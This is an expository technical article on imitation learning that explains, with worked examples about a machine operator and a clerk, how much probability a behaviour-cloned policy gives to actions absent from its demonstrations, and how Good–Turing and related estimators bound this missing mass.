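# How much probability an imitation-learned policy gives to actions its demonstrators never took

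## What does it mean to give probability to an action never demonstrated?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from records of someone else acting, without a separate score for how good each action was. Engineers have applied it to self-driving cars, robots and games, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) also counts text generation among its uses. The records are always finite, and any method that learns from them also determines, by design or by accident, how much probability to leave on actions that never occur in them.

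A policy assigns a probability to every available action in each situation. The demonstrator is the person or policy whose actions are recorded, and the imitator is the policy trained on those records. The probability that the demonstrator takes action a in situation s is p(a | s), and the probability that the imitator does so is q(a | s). A demonstration is one recorded pair of situation and action. *Physical AI* (2026) classifies these as observations and commanded actions for a robot. For a language model, they are a stretch of text and the word that comes next. Several people often supply the demonstrations, and they count as one demonstrator with a mixed policy. If ten clerks contribute equally and only one uses a certain reply, one time in five, the mixed policy gives that reply a probability of 2 per cent.

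The most widely used method is behavioural cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning and trains a policy to predict the recorded action from the situation. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents the method assuming that the expert acts optimally. The question of unseen actions doesn't depend on that assumption, and Foster and colleagues drop it, allowing a demonstrator who is mediocre, random or both. Randomness matters because a demonstrator who varies may take actions that were never recorded, whereas a single demonstration shows everything a consistent demonstrator would do in that situation.

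The record can lack situations as well as actions. *Physical AI* points out that expert demonstrations rarely cover the failures and recoveries a robot encounters once deployed. In a situation with no demonstrations, every action is unseen. We start with the simplest case, a single situation that recurs many times in the record, and drop s from the notation.

### How far the copy is from the original

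Behavioural cloning usually minimises the log loss. For n demonstrations with actions a₁, …, aₙ it is

L(q) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log q(aᵢ),

the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the imitator gave to the action that occurred. With natural logarithms, an action that the imitator rated at 50 per cent adds 0.69 to the sum, an action rated at 1 per cent adds 4.6, and an action rated at zero makes the loss infinite. Minimising this loss is the same as maximum likelihood estimation (choosing the policy under which the record was most probable), and Foster and colleagues describe it as ubiquitous in practice and as the basis of language modelling.

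The sum has no term for an unseen action. Any probability given to such an action is taken from the recorded ones, so if q can be any distribution, the minimum is at the recorded frequencies. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) writes this count-based clone as T(a)/T, where T(a) is how often the action occurs and T is the number of demonstrations in that situation, so an unseen action gets exactly zero. If that action then appears in a new demonstration, the loss is infinite. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) argues that language models give a little probability to almost every word because the loss on an observed word goes to infinity as its probability under the model goes to zero.

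The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures the loss on fresh demonstrations against the best achievable:

KL(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a) log [p(a)/q(a)].

KL(p‖q), where p is the demonstrator's distribution and q the imitator's, is the imitator's expected log loss on new actions from the demonstrator, minus the loss that the demonstrator's own probabilities would incur. The order of the two distributions matters. An action that the demonstrator never takes adds nothing to the sum in KL(p‖q), however often the imitator takes it, but if the imitator gives that action any probability at all, KL(q‖p) is infinite. Suppose the imitator takes such an action one time in a hundred and otherwise copies the demonstrator perfectly. Then KL(p‖q) is about 0.01 and KL(q‖p) is infinite. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses a case of this kind to make the point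 that imitation can typically be relied on to keep only KL(p‖q) small.

Total variation is the third measure, and it is symmetric:

TV(p, q) = max over events E of |p(E) − q(E)| = ½ Σₐ |p(a) − q(a)|.

It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to the same event. In the example just given, it is 0.01 whichever policy comes first.

### Three quantities that need not agree

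Let U be the set of unseen actions, those that do not occur in the demonstrations. An excluded action is one with p(a) = 0, which the demonstrator would never take. Provided the record is accurate, every excluded action is unseen, but an unseen action need not be excluded. Three sums then come apart:

- the missing mass, M = Σ p(a) over a in U, which is the demonstrator's own probability of doing something absent from the record;
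- the imitator's unseen mass, Q = Σ q(a) over the same set U;
- the part of Q on excluded actions, Σ q(a) over those a with p(a) = 0.

*Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) gives the standard statistical definition of M, the total probability of the symbols that a sample leaves out. M depends on the record as well as the demonstrator, since a second record of the same length would leave out other actions and have a different M. We can't calculate M directly from the record because p is unknown. Q is easier to calculate. If we can list the possible actions, we add up the trained imitator's probabilities for the unseen ones. To calculate the excluded part of Q, we also need to know which actions have p(a) = 0, and this information usually has to come from outside the data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses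 a similar quantity as a language model's error rate, defined as the probability the model gives to a set of invalid texts, assuming that the training distribution gives that set probability zero.

An example with three actions shows how much the sums can differ. In a certain situation, a machine operator lets the machine run with probability 0.90, stops it with probability 0.10, and never opens the guard while the blade is turning. In all ten demonstrations the operator lets the machine run, which happens about 35 per cent of the time. Stopping the machine and opening the guard are both unseen, but only opening the guard is excluded, and M is 0.10. Here are three possible imitators.

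| Policy | Run | Stop | Open guard | Q | Part of Q on excluded actions | KL(p‖q) | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| Imitator A | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Imitator B | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | infinite | 0.10 |
| Imitator C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | infinite | 0.10 |

For imitator A, the missing mass is 0.10, the unseen mass is 0.20, and the excluded part of the unseen mass is 0.15. Imitator B's Q equals M, but all of it is on the wrong action, so matching the total does not ensure that the probability is on the right actions. Imitator C, the count-based clone, has the lowest possible log loss on the ten demonstrations but never stops the machine. The distance measures give different rankings. KL(p‖q) is lowest for A, even though A opens the guard most often, while total variation is the same for B and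 C, even though B opens the guard one time in ten and C never does.

### A clerk with 200 replies

In a larger example, closer to real records, a clerk answers one kind of request, and each reply is one of 200 possible actions. The record holds 1,000 replies, in which 80 distinct actions appear and 120 do not. Of those 80 actions, 30 occur exactly once (these are the singletons), and the other 50 account for the remaining 970 replies.

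The count-based clone gives those 120 actions zero probability, so its Q is 0. Wagenmaker and colleagues also study an imitator that averages over every policy the demonstrator might have had, weighted by how well each fits the record. If all policies are equally likely beforehand, the average gives each action (T(a) + 1)/(T + A), where A is the number of possible actions. An unseen reply then gets 1/1,200, and Q is 120/1,200, or 10 per cent. Both rules have a reasonable derivation and use the same thousand replies. The Good–Turing estimate of M, the number of singletons divided by the number of demonstrations, is 3 per cent, between the two values of Q.

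The absence of any one of the 120 unseen replies from the clerk's record of 1,000 requests is only weak evidence that the clerk would never give it. If requests are independent, a reply that the clerk uses once in 4,000 requests has about a 78 per cent chance of being absent from the record, compared with 100 per cent for a reply the clerk never uses. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) says that "unseen types are easily mistaken for nonexistent types" because the observed catalogue looks like the whole world. It also describes how the statisticians Efron and Thisted treated Shakespeare's known writings as a sample of his vocabulary. Their models were consistent with his knowing at least 35,000 further words that he never used in those writings.

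### Too little and too much

One of the 120 replies might be the one the clerk keeps for suspected fraud, and an imitator with Q = 0 can never give that reply. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove a theorem about this problem for the count-based clone. They construct environments in which, unless the record holds at least 1/(20ε) demonstrated episodes, there is at least a 50% chance that no policy restricted to the clone's actions comes within ε of the demonstrator's expected reward. For ε = 0.001, the threshold is 50 episodes. The environments are worst cases, chosen to make the clone fail, so the theorem doesn't show how often the problem arises. It does show that trying out the clone's own actions and keeping the best can't fix the problem, because an action with probability zero is never tried.

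Coverage prevents this by requiring that q(a) ≥ γ p(a) for every action, where γ is a fixed fraction above zero. With coverage γ, finding one of the demonstrator's actions by sampling takes up to 1/γ times as many attempts from the imitator as from the demonstrator. Imitator A in the table has coverage of one half, since it stops the machine with probability 0.05 and the demonstrator does so with probability 0.10. B and C have no coverage. But A also opens the guard most often, which coverage doesn't measure, because an excluded action has p(a) = 0 and the condition becomes q(a) ≥ 0, which always holds.

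Some evidence from simulated robots suggests that the first kind of loss is real. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained policies for simulated arms on human demonstrations, then sampled several actions at a time from each policy and picked the most promising one. On a lifting task, ordinary cloning succeeded 59.4 per cent of the time, while a version that spread its actions more widely where the demonstrations left doubt succeeded 74.2 per cent of the time. On a second task, adding the same amount of noise everywhere did slightly better than this targeted spread (77.9 against 75.0 per cent), so the results support adding some spread more strongly than they support any particular way of placing it.

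Giving too much probability to unseen actions causes a different problem, because a single such action can lead the imitator into situations where it has no demonstrations to go on. Hewitt and colleagues built a simple language model that used counts to predict each word from the four before it, then mixed in a small uniform probability on all words. The model's text was locally coherent without the uniform part, but with it the text turned to nonsense as soon as the model sampled a word that the counts had ruled out. From then on, the four-word history was one that had never appeared in the training data, so the next word was drawn only from the uniform distribution.

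Refusing all unseen actions would prevent this, and Kalai and colleagues observe that a model which only repeats texts from an error-free training set makes no errors. But such a model fails to match the distribution of language, which consists mostly of sentences nobody has written before. Cohen and colleagues argue that in an unfamiliar situation, a Bayesian imitator (one that weighs every hypothesis about the demonstrator by its fit to the record) has to give real credence to many actions the demonstrator would never take, because the record doesn't contain enough evidence to rule them out. Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to maximise a reward, can then amplify that credence.

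Hewitt and colleagues put both harms into one formula for text generation. It is a weighted sum of the probability the demonstrator gives to words the generator can no longer produce and the probability the generator gives to words the demonstrator would never produce. The weights do not come from the data. An awkward word in a draft letter does very little harm, but opening a machine guard may lead to the loss of a hand, so a sensible value of Q for drafting letters could be reckless for operating machinery.

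### Why a network never gives exactly zero

The count-based clone can give an action probability zero. Most neural networks that choose among a list of actions cannot, because of their last step. The network computes a score z(a) for each action, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

q(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ_b exp(z(b)).

Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total so that the results add up to one. Since the exponential of any finite number is above zero, every action gets some probability, or, as *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) puts it, the distribution "always has full support". Dividing all scores by a constant called the temperature makes the distribution more or less peaked but never produces a zero, as *Sparse Communication via Mixed Distributions* (2021) explains. *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax* (2018) notes that for one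 action to get probability exactly 1, the scores of all the others would have to tend to minus infinity.

Designers can give some actions a probability of exactly zero. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* proposes a replacement for softmax that often returns exact zeros, and many text generators cut off the least likely words after training. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that a high enough cut-off removes every word with true probability zero, provided the model never underestimates a word's probability by more than a known factor. The same cut-off necessarily removes some words that people do use.

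An unmodified softmax guarantees only that Q is above zero. Suppose that in the clerk's case all 80 recorded replies have the same score and all 120 unseen replies share a lower one. Then Q depends only on the gap between the two scores. A trained network would have 200 different scores, but two are enough to show the range of Q.

| Gap between recorded and unseen scores | Q |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
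| 2 | 17% |
| 5 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.007% |
| 20 | about 3 in a billion |

Training on the log loss widens the gap. If each score can move freely, the slope of the loss with respect to an unseen action's score is q(a), which is always positive. Every pass over the record therefore lowers that score, by less and less as q(a) shrinks. With enough training, Q would get arbitrarily close to zero, and the softmax's probabilities would approach those of the count-based clone.

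Actual training stops well before that. Language models are often trained on each text only once, so every step uses words that are new to the model. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this is one reason the models keep some probability in reserve. The scores in a network also can't change independently, because the same internal features serve many actions. Training a model on "house" in some context will also raise the probability of "home" there. An unseen reply that resembles the clerk's common ones may therefore gain probability during training while another unseen reply loses it, regardless of whether the clerk would ever give the first one.

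## How likely were the demonstrators to do something new?

The record shows how often the demonstrator took each action, though not the underlying probabilities, and the rare actions are informative about M. A clerk will probably give more new replies if many of the replies in a record of a thousand requests appear only once, but probably won't if every reply appears dozens of times.

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance of something new is the number of singletons divided by the number of demonstrations, which for the clerk is 30/1,000, or 3 per cent. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, based on wartime code-breaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2025), it was in wide use several decades before anyone had a satisfying theory of why it works so well.

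The Good–Turing estimate requires the demonstrations to be i.i.d., since dependence between them can invalidate the argument behind it. It also requires a fixed rule for when two actions are the same, because "Thanks" and "Thank you" could count as two singletons or as one reply seen twice.

### Leaving out one demonstration at a time

M is the chance that the next demonstration will show an action absent from the record. We can estimate it by treating each existing demonstration in turn as the next one, and counting how often its action appears in none of the others. This happens exactly when the action occurs once in the full record, so the estimate is the number of such actions, called singletons, divided by the number of demonstrations. Hsu (2025) derives the estimate this way in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, as a case of leave-one-out cross-validation.

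*Improved Bounds for Minimax Risk of Estimating Missing Mass*, by Acharya, Bao and colleagues, illustrates its notation with the word "abracadabra", which can also serve as a small test case if treated as a record of eleven letters. Only c and d occur once, so two of the eleven letters do not appear among the other ten, and the estimated chance that the next letter is new is 2/11, or 18 per cent.

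The algebra is short. Let N be the number of demonstrations. An action with probability p(a) is absent from all of them with probability (1 − p(a))^N, so the average of M over all possible records is

E[M] = Σₐ p(a) (1 − p(a))^N.

The same action is a singleton with probability N p(a) (1 − p(a))^(N−1), since any one of the N demonstrations may show it and the other N − 1 must not. Summing over actions and dividing by N gives the average of the Good–Turing estimate, GT:

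E[GT] = Σₐ p(a) (1 − p(a))^(N−1).

The two formulas differ only in the exponent. On average, the estimate is exactly right for a record with one demonstration fewer, which makes sense, because each leave-one-out trial compares an action with only N − 1 others. For the full record it is slightly too high, by

E[GT] − E[M] = Σₐ p(a)² (1 − p(a))^(N−1).

This bias is between 0 and 1/N. It is an average of the terms p(a) (1 − p(a))^(N−1), with weights p(a). Each term is at most 1/N because N p(a) (1 − p(a))^(N−1) is a probability and therefore at most 1. For the clerk, the bias is at most a tenth of a percentage point, compared with an estimate of 3 per cent.

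### How far off a single estimate can be

A small bias means only that the errors nearly cancel over many records, and the builder of an imitator usually has one. Kalai and colleagues restate a guarantee for a single record, which they take from work by David McAllester and Luis Ortiz in 2003. With probability at least 1 − γ,

|M − GT| ≤ 1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/N).

The proof adds up three errors. The first is the bias, 1/N. The second arises because M varies with the record. The probability that M is more than ε above its average is at most exp(−Nε²), and the same bound holds for falling more than ε below it. The third arises because the number of singletons also varies. Replacing one demonstration changes that number by at most two, and a standard inequality for such quantities limits how far the estimate is likely to be from its average. The constant 2.42 is 1 + √2, rounded up.

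*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) quotes the earlier guarantee that McAllester and Robert Schapire proved in 2000. At 95 per cent confidence (γ = 0.05), the two margins are:

| Demonstrations | Margin from the 2000 result | Margin from the 2003 result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±2.1 | ±0.16 |
| 10,000 | ±0.79 | ±0.051 |
| 100,000 | ±0.29 | ±0.016 |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.11 | ±0.005 |

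M lies between 0 and 1, so a margin of 2.1 rules out no values. The later margin is informative but wide, placing the clerk's M between 0 and 19 per cent. With 100,000 replies and the same estimate of 3 per cent, the range would be 1.4 to 4.6 per cent.

An interval like this can show that a record is badly incomplete. If 400 of the clerk's 1,000 replies were singletons, M would be at least 24 per cent, whatever the clerk's habits. The interval can also rule out a large M, but it can't show that M is zero or even tiny, because the margin remains when there are no singletons. With no singletons in a thousand demonstrations, M could still be as high as 16 per cent. Lowering that limit to one in a million by this formula would take about 26 trillion demonstrations. The interval also applies only to the total, so it doesn't show how M divides among the 120 unseen replies or which of them the clerk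 would never give.

The usual error is far smaller than the guaranteed margin. Rajaraman and colleagues worked out the mean squared error of the estimate. With F₁ for the number of singletons and F₂ for the number of actions that occur exactly twice, it is

(1/N) · E[2F₂/N + (F₁/N)(1 − F₁/N)],

plus a remainder that shrinks faster than 1/N. Suppose ten of the clerk's replies occur exactly twice. Putting the observed counts into the formula gives a typical error of 0.7 percentage points, so a fair summary of the clerk's M is 3 per cent, give or take 0.7. That is an estimate of the error and comes with no guarantee, since the counts in the formula are themselves subject to chance.

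The guaranteed margin is wider because it must cover every possible demonstrator. Rajaraman and colleagues found a hard case for Good–Turing in a demonstrator who chooses with equal probability among about 1.17 N actions, or some 1,170 replies for a record of 1,000. The mean squared error is then 0.608/N, and Acharya and colleagues proved that no demonstrator makes it larger, again up to a remainder. For a thousand demonstrations, that is a typical error of 2.5 percentage points. Chebyshev's inequality, a general-purpose rule, converts this into a margin of ±0.11 at 95 per cent confidence, if the remainder is small enough to ignore. This is tighter than ±0.16, but at 99 per cent it is wider (±0.25 against ±0.19).

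No estimator can do much better than Good–Turing against the worst demonstrator. Acharya and colleagues showed that every estimator has a mean squared error of at least 0.570/N for some demonstrator, which is only about 6 per cent below Good–Turing's worst case. They reached the lower figure with an estimator built for demonstrators who use all their actions equally often. It works out how many actions such a demonstrator must have from the number of distinct ones in the record, then subtracts those already seen. The clerk's replies are far from equally common, and for them the same method gives an M of about four in a million. That is not credible with 30 singletons in the record, and it shows how much an assumption about the demonstrator can change the answer.

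### Bounds for one action and bounds for all of them

People who check records for a particular danger often use a much tighter bound, the rule of three. It applies to a single action chosen before looking at the records, such as a reply that promises a refund without authority. If the action has probability p, the chance that it is absent from N independent demonstrations is (1 − p)^N. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/N, because ln 20 is about 3. So if the reply never occurs in 1,000 demonstrations, its probability is at most 0.003, with 95 per cent confidence.

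Each of the 120 unseen replies has a probability below 0.003, but M may still be large, because many small probabilities can add up to a large one. Suppose a clerk chooses with equal probability among 10,000 replies. Each has a probability of 0.0001, well within the bound of 0.003. A thousand requests can reveal at most a thousand of these replies, so at least 9,000 remain unseen and M is at least 90 per cent.

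Adding up the separate bounds doesn't help much. For the 120 unseen replies the sum is 0.36, and it doesn't hold with 95 per cent confidence, because each bound has its own chance of failing. For the bounds on all 200 possible replies to hold together with 95 per cent confidence, each must hold with 99.975 per cent confidence. The bound for each unseen reply then rises to 0.0083 and their sum to 0.995, which is barely below 1, the maximum for any probability.

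The rule of three applies to a whole group of actions if the group was chosen in advance. If a supervisor lists ten forbidden replies and none occurs in the next 1,000 requests, the rule puts their total probability at no more than 0.003. The set of unseen actions doesn't meet this condition, because it is chosen after the fact to contain only actions missing from the record.

Splitting the record avoids this problem. The first 500 replies define a set of unseen actions, so the set is fixed before the other 500 are used to test it. Suppose 24 of the second 500 replies show something absent from the first 500, which is about what 30 singletons and a few more rare replies would produce. An ordinary confidence bound for a proportion then limits the missing mass of the first half to about 7 per cent. The full record leaves out no more than its first half does, so its M is also at most about 7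 per cent, well below the 19 per cent from the general interval. If none of the second 500 had been new, the bound would be 3/500, or 0.6 per cent. Showing that M is below one in a million would still take about three million test demonstrations, none of them new.

Knowing the number of possible actions, K, gives yet another bound, and this one doesn't require any counting. The formula for E[M] has one term per action, p(1 − p)^N, which is at most p e^(−pN). Write t for pN and the term becomes (1/N) t e^(−t). Rajaraman and colleagues use the fact that t e^(−t) is never larger than 1/e, its value at t = 1. Adding up K such terms gives

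E[M] ≤ K/(eN).

With 200 possible replies and 1,000 demonstrations, the average M is at most 0.074. A clerk could nearly reach this limit by giving one standard reply 80 per cent of the time and each of the other 199 replies once in a thousand requests. Replies with that probability add the most to the average M, because a rarer reply would add less when missing and a more common one would probably be in the record already.

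K/(eN) limits the average of M over records, so M can exceed it in a single unlucky record. The proof of the Good–Turing interval also limits how far M rises above its average. At 95 per cent confidence, this adds 0.055 and brings the bound to 13 per cent. The table lists the figures for the clerk.

| Quantity | Information used | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of one reply named in advance and never seen | 1,000 replies without it | at most 0.3% |
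| Good–Turing estimate of M | 30 singletons | 3% |
| M, with 95% confidence | 30 singletons | 0 to 19% |
| M, with 95% confidence | 24 novelties in a second half of 500 | at most 7% |
| M, averaged over records | 200 possible replies | at most 7.4% |
| M, with 95% confidence | 200 possible replies | at most 13% |

With a list of 200 replies, the bound K/(eN) is competitive. For free text, the number of possible replies, K, is so large that the bound would be far above 1. Good–Turing and the split record don't use K, so they still work for free text.

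### Two demonstrators, one record

The margins so far have been differences in percentage points, but for some purposes the ratio between the estimate and M matters more. If M is one in 100,000 and an imitator handles ten million requests a year, a faithful copy will do something unrecorded about 100 times. An estimate of ten in 100,000 would predict 1,000 times, even though it differs from M by less than 0.01 percentage points. The ratio also matters because language models are scored by the logarithm of a probability, and an error in a logarithm depends on a ratio (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015, *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*).

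They proved that there is no estimator for which the estimate divided by M approaches 1 for every demonstrator as the amount of i.i.d. data grows. For any estimator, there is a demonstrator with infinitely many possible actions for whom the estimate misses M by more than a fixed fraction, with more than a fixed probability, at infinitely many record lengths.

Their proof starts from a demonstrator whose actions follow a geometric distribution, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. They split every action after the first into two, one with a quarter of the original action's probability and the other with three quarters. For each pair, they can choose independently which action gets the larger share.

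Suppose two demonstrators, Anna and Ben, agree on all the more common pairs but disagree about one pair far down the list. Anna gives the first twin ¼ of that pair's probability, and Ben gives it ¾. Suppose also that a record contains every more common action and the first twin, but not the second twin or anything rarer. If the pair's total probability is 1 unit, everything rarer also adds up to 1 unit, because each pair is half as probable as the one before it. Anna's missing mass is therefore ¾ + 1 = 1.75 units and Ben's is ¼ + 1 = 1.25 units, a ratio of 7 to 5.

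An estimator uses only the record, so it must return the same number for Anna and Ben. A number very close to 1.75 is wrong for Ben, and one very close to 1.25 is wrong for Anna. Mossel and Ohannessian show that such records aren't too unusual by using a coupling, which draws two records together so that each follows its own demonstrator's probabilities and the two match as often as possible. At a record length of 6.5 × 2^k for the k-th pair, the two records are identical and have the required pattern with a probability of at least 2 in 10,000, however large k is.

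The estimator must then fail for at least one of the two. The construction takes that demonstrator's version of the pair, moves one pair down the list, doubles the length of the record, and repeats. These choices define a single demonstrator for whom the estimator keeps failing, however long the record grows. Designing the estimator specifically for this family of twins wouldn't help.

The fraction and the probability in the proof are both only 1 in 10,000, but Mossel and Ohannessian say they made no serious effort to improve them. The theorem rules out arbitrarily precise estimates, but not rough ones. An estimate of 1.46 units, for example, would be within 17 per cent of the truth for both Anna and Ben. The proof leaves open whether some estimator always gets within, say, a factor of two. It does establish that collecting more data can't remove the last part of the error, and that an accurate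 ratio requires some knowledge of the demonstrator from outside the record.

### Why heavy tails help

Good–Turing fails on much simpler demonstrators than these. The machine operator from the earlier example let the machine run in all ten demonstrations, so there are no singletons and the estimate is zero, although M is 10 per cent. With the plain halving distribution, the expected number of singletons stays at about 1.4 whether the record has a thousand demonstrations or a million, and about one record in five contains none. The estimate therefore varies by chance between 0, 1/N, 2/N and 3/N. These errors soon become negligible in percentage points as N grows, but they don't shrink relative to M, which is itself of the order of 1/N.

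A heavy-tailed demonstrator has so many rare actions that new ones keep appearing at a substantial rate. For example, if an action's probability is proportional to 1/x², where x is its rank from most to least common, a thousand demonstrations contain about 22 singletons on average, and 100,000 contain about 220. The count typically varies by about a fifth of its size when it is 22, and by less than a tenth when it is 220. As the record grows, the ratio of the estimate to M approaches 1.

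Good–Turing gets the ratio right whenever the expected number of singletons grows without limit, according to a theorem by Anna Ben-Hamou and colleagues that Mossel and Ohannessian cite. Power laws such as 1/x² meet this condition, as do some distributions with thinner tails whose probabilities fall more slowly than geometrically. Mossel and Ohannessian say language often has a heavy tail, which helps explain the method's long success with words. An operator with a few routine actions and a handful of emergency ones has no such tail, and the probabilities of emergency actions are among those we would most like to know.

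Even when the tail is light, it may be possible to estimate the probability of unseen actions if the tail's shape is known. For a plain geometric distribution, Mossel and Ohannessian estimate the rate of decline from the average rank of the recorded actions, extend the curve to the unseen actions and add up their probabilities. The ratio of this estimate to the true value approaches one as the record grows, because a single number determines the whole tail and can be estimated from the common actions. No estimator works for the twins, because each pair has its own setting, which can't be inferred from the more common actions. For real demonstrators, an analyst has to assume the shape of the tail, and the record offers little way to check that assumption for the rare and unseen actions.

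### Estimators that beat Good–Turing

The limits above concern the worst demonstrator. For milder ones, *How Much Is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) finds some improvement over Good–Turing by reexamining its bias. The paper shows that the average M equals an alternating sum. The first term, the only one Good–Turing keeps, is the expected number of actions seen once, divided by N. The second subtracts a small correction for actions seen twice, the third adds one for actions seen three times, and so on, with a final remainder that shrinks exponentially as N grows.

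Using all the terms in Lee and Böhme's formula removes almost all of the bias but barely changes the error. With 100 equally likely actions and 100 demonstrations, Good–Turing has a bias of 0.0037 and the full formula has a bias of about 10⁻²⁰⁰. Both have a mean squared error of 0.00235, to three digits, because nearly all of the error comes from chance variation in which actions the demonstrations include.

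The researchers therefore tried to reduce the error due to luck instead. The average M can be written in an enormous number of equivalent ways, and each suggests an estimator with its own variance. Their program starts from one of these expressions, changes it at random, keeps the candidates with the lowest predicted error, and repeats. Predicting the error requires an estimate of the demonstrator's distribution, which the program builds from the same record, partly with Good–Turing.

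Lee and Böhme tested the program on six kinds of distribution with 100 actions. The search took about a minute. On average, the squared error was 76 per cent of Good–Turing's with 50 demonstrations, 79 per cent with 100, and 87 per cent with 200. The gain is modest, since a squared error 80 per cent as large means a typical error only about 11 per cent smaller. When they reused the formula found for one sample on an extended sample two to ten times as long, the gain was smaller still, with a squared error between 91 and 100 per cent of Good–Turing's.

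They also tested their formulas on real data. For a sample of 50 from an Australian population dataset with 104 regions, the true M was 0.476. Good–Turing's estimates mostly fell between 0.32 and 0.64, while theirs mostly fell between 0.41 and 0.57 and had a quarter of Good–Turing's squared error. On data about which characters speak in Shakespeare's plays, the advantage was 29 per cent with 100 observations but only about 2 per cent with 500. Each formula suits the distribution it was found for, and one tuned to a steep distribution did badly on a uniform one. None has a confidence interval like Good–Turing's.

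Han and colleagues address the larger problem of estimating the probability of every action, seen and unseen. They judge an estimate q by KL(p‖q), where p is the demonstrator's distribution. Good's method was also meant for this. It gives each action seen y times a probability that depends on how many actions occurred y + 1 times, and it spreads the estimate of M evenly over the unseen actions. In the clerk's case, each unseen reply gets 0.03/120, or one in 4,000. But the number of actions seen exactly y times varies irregularly with y. If twelve actions occur seven times and none occurs eight times, the original formula gives those twelve a probability of zero. Practitioners smooth these numbers by hand, and the result depends on how they do it.

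The alternative treats the actions' probabilities as draws from an unknown common distribution, and finds the distribution that makes the observed counts most likely. Statisticians call this non-parametric maximum likelihood because it doesn't assume a particular shape for the distribution. Each action's estimated probability is then the average, under that distribution, for actions with the same count. Actions seen more often always get higher probabilities, and the experiments didn't require setting a smoothing parameter.

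Han and colleagues compare both methods with an ideal estimator that has the list of true probabilities but not which action each belongs to. In the worst case, their method's excess KL divergence over this estimator shrinks like N^(−2/3), leaving out logarithmic factors. For a widely used version of Good–Turing, it shrinks no faster than about N^(−1/2) when there are many possible actions. With a million demonstrations, N^(−2/3) is 0.0001 and N^(−1/2) is 0.001. But the logarithmic factor in the proof is so large that the theorem alone gives no useful figure for any realistic record, so the experiments are better evidence. In them, the new method did better on *Hamlet*, the first volume of *The Lord of the Rings* and American census data. On some simulated power laws, Good–Turing did better at first but lost its advantage as the sample grew.

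One of their experiments uses the kind of outside knowledge that the impossibility theorem requires. They learned the common distribution from *Hamlet* alone and applied it to a fifth of the words in each of the other 38 plays. It beat Good–Turing on 32 of them, and on 18 it beat the version fitted to the play itself. It didn't carry over to Tolkien. For imitation, this suggests that one clerk's record could help estimate how much is missing from a similar clerk's shorter record. However, the method requires the number of possible actions as an input, and because it estimates the whole distribution, a lower KL divergence doesn't guarantee a better estimate of M.

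### Actions seen too few times

M excludes any action that has occurred even once, although an imitator learns very little from a single example about when an action is appropriate. The blind-spot mass extends M to include such rare actions. It is the demonstrator's total probability on actions that occur fewer than τ times in the record, where τ is a threshold the analyst must choose. With τ = 1, it equals M.

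The Good–Turing argument extends with it. Lee and Böhme give the standard estimate for the total probability of all actions seen exactly k times, which is (k + 1) F₍ₖ₊₁₎/N, where F₍ₖ₊₁₎ is the number of actions seen k + 1 times. Adding these up for every k below τ gives the estimate of the blind-spot mass:

(F₁ + 2F₂ + … + τF_τ)/N.

This estimate is the share of the record made up of actions that occur at most τ times. Leaving out one demonstration at a time shows why. If the omitted action occurs at most τ times in the full record, fewer than τ occurrences remain, and the trial counts as a blind spot.

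Suppose the clerk's record has the 30 singletons, the ten replies seen twice, and eight seen three times. With τ = 3, the estimate is (30 + 20 + 24)/1,000, or 7.4 per cent. About one request in 14 would then need a reply that appears at most twice in the record, more than double the share given by M alone.

The same formula shows that counts overstate the probability of rare actions that did occur. The clerk's 30 singletons make up 3 per cent of the record, so the count-based clone gives them 3 per cent of its probability, but their true total is estimated at 2F₂/N, or 2 per cent. On average, an action that has occurred has a lower true probability than its frequency suggests, because equally rare actions that happened not to occur are left out of the comparison. The clone therefore gives the singletons 1.5 times their estimated probability and gives the unseen replies none.

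## How much probability must the imitator give to unseen actions?

Good–Turing and related methods estimate M, the demonstrator's missing mass, but M alone does not limit Q. If a designer knew the clerk's M was exactly 3 per cent, they could still build an imitator that never gives an unseen reply, or one that almost always does. To link Q to M, we must also assume something about how well the imitator performs, and the required Q depends on how we measure performance.

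### Closeness in total variation

The event "the next action is an unseen one" has probability M under the demonstrator and Q under the imitator, and the gap on any single event can't exceed the total variation. If the total variation is at most ε, then

M − ε ≤ Q ≤ M + ε.

For the clerk, with M = 0.03 and ε = 0.01, Q must lie between 0.02 and 0.04. If ε is 0.03 or more, the lower limit is zero, so an imitator can give all 120 unseen replies zero probability and still count as close. The count-based clone has Q = 0, so its total variation distance from the demonstrator is at least M.

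In practice M has to be estimated, and the error in the estimate adds to ε. The general confidence interval for the clerk's M starts at zero, so it gives no lower limit on Q, but splitting the record does give one. A designer could train an imitator on only the first 500 replies. Of the other 500, 24 show something new, so M for the first half is at least about 3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If this imitator is within 0.01 of the clerk, its Q must be at least about 2 per cent.

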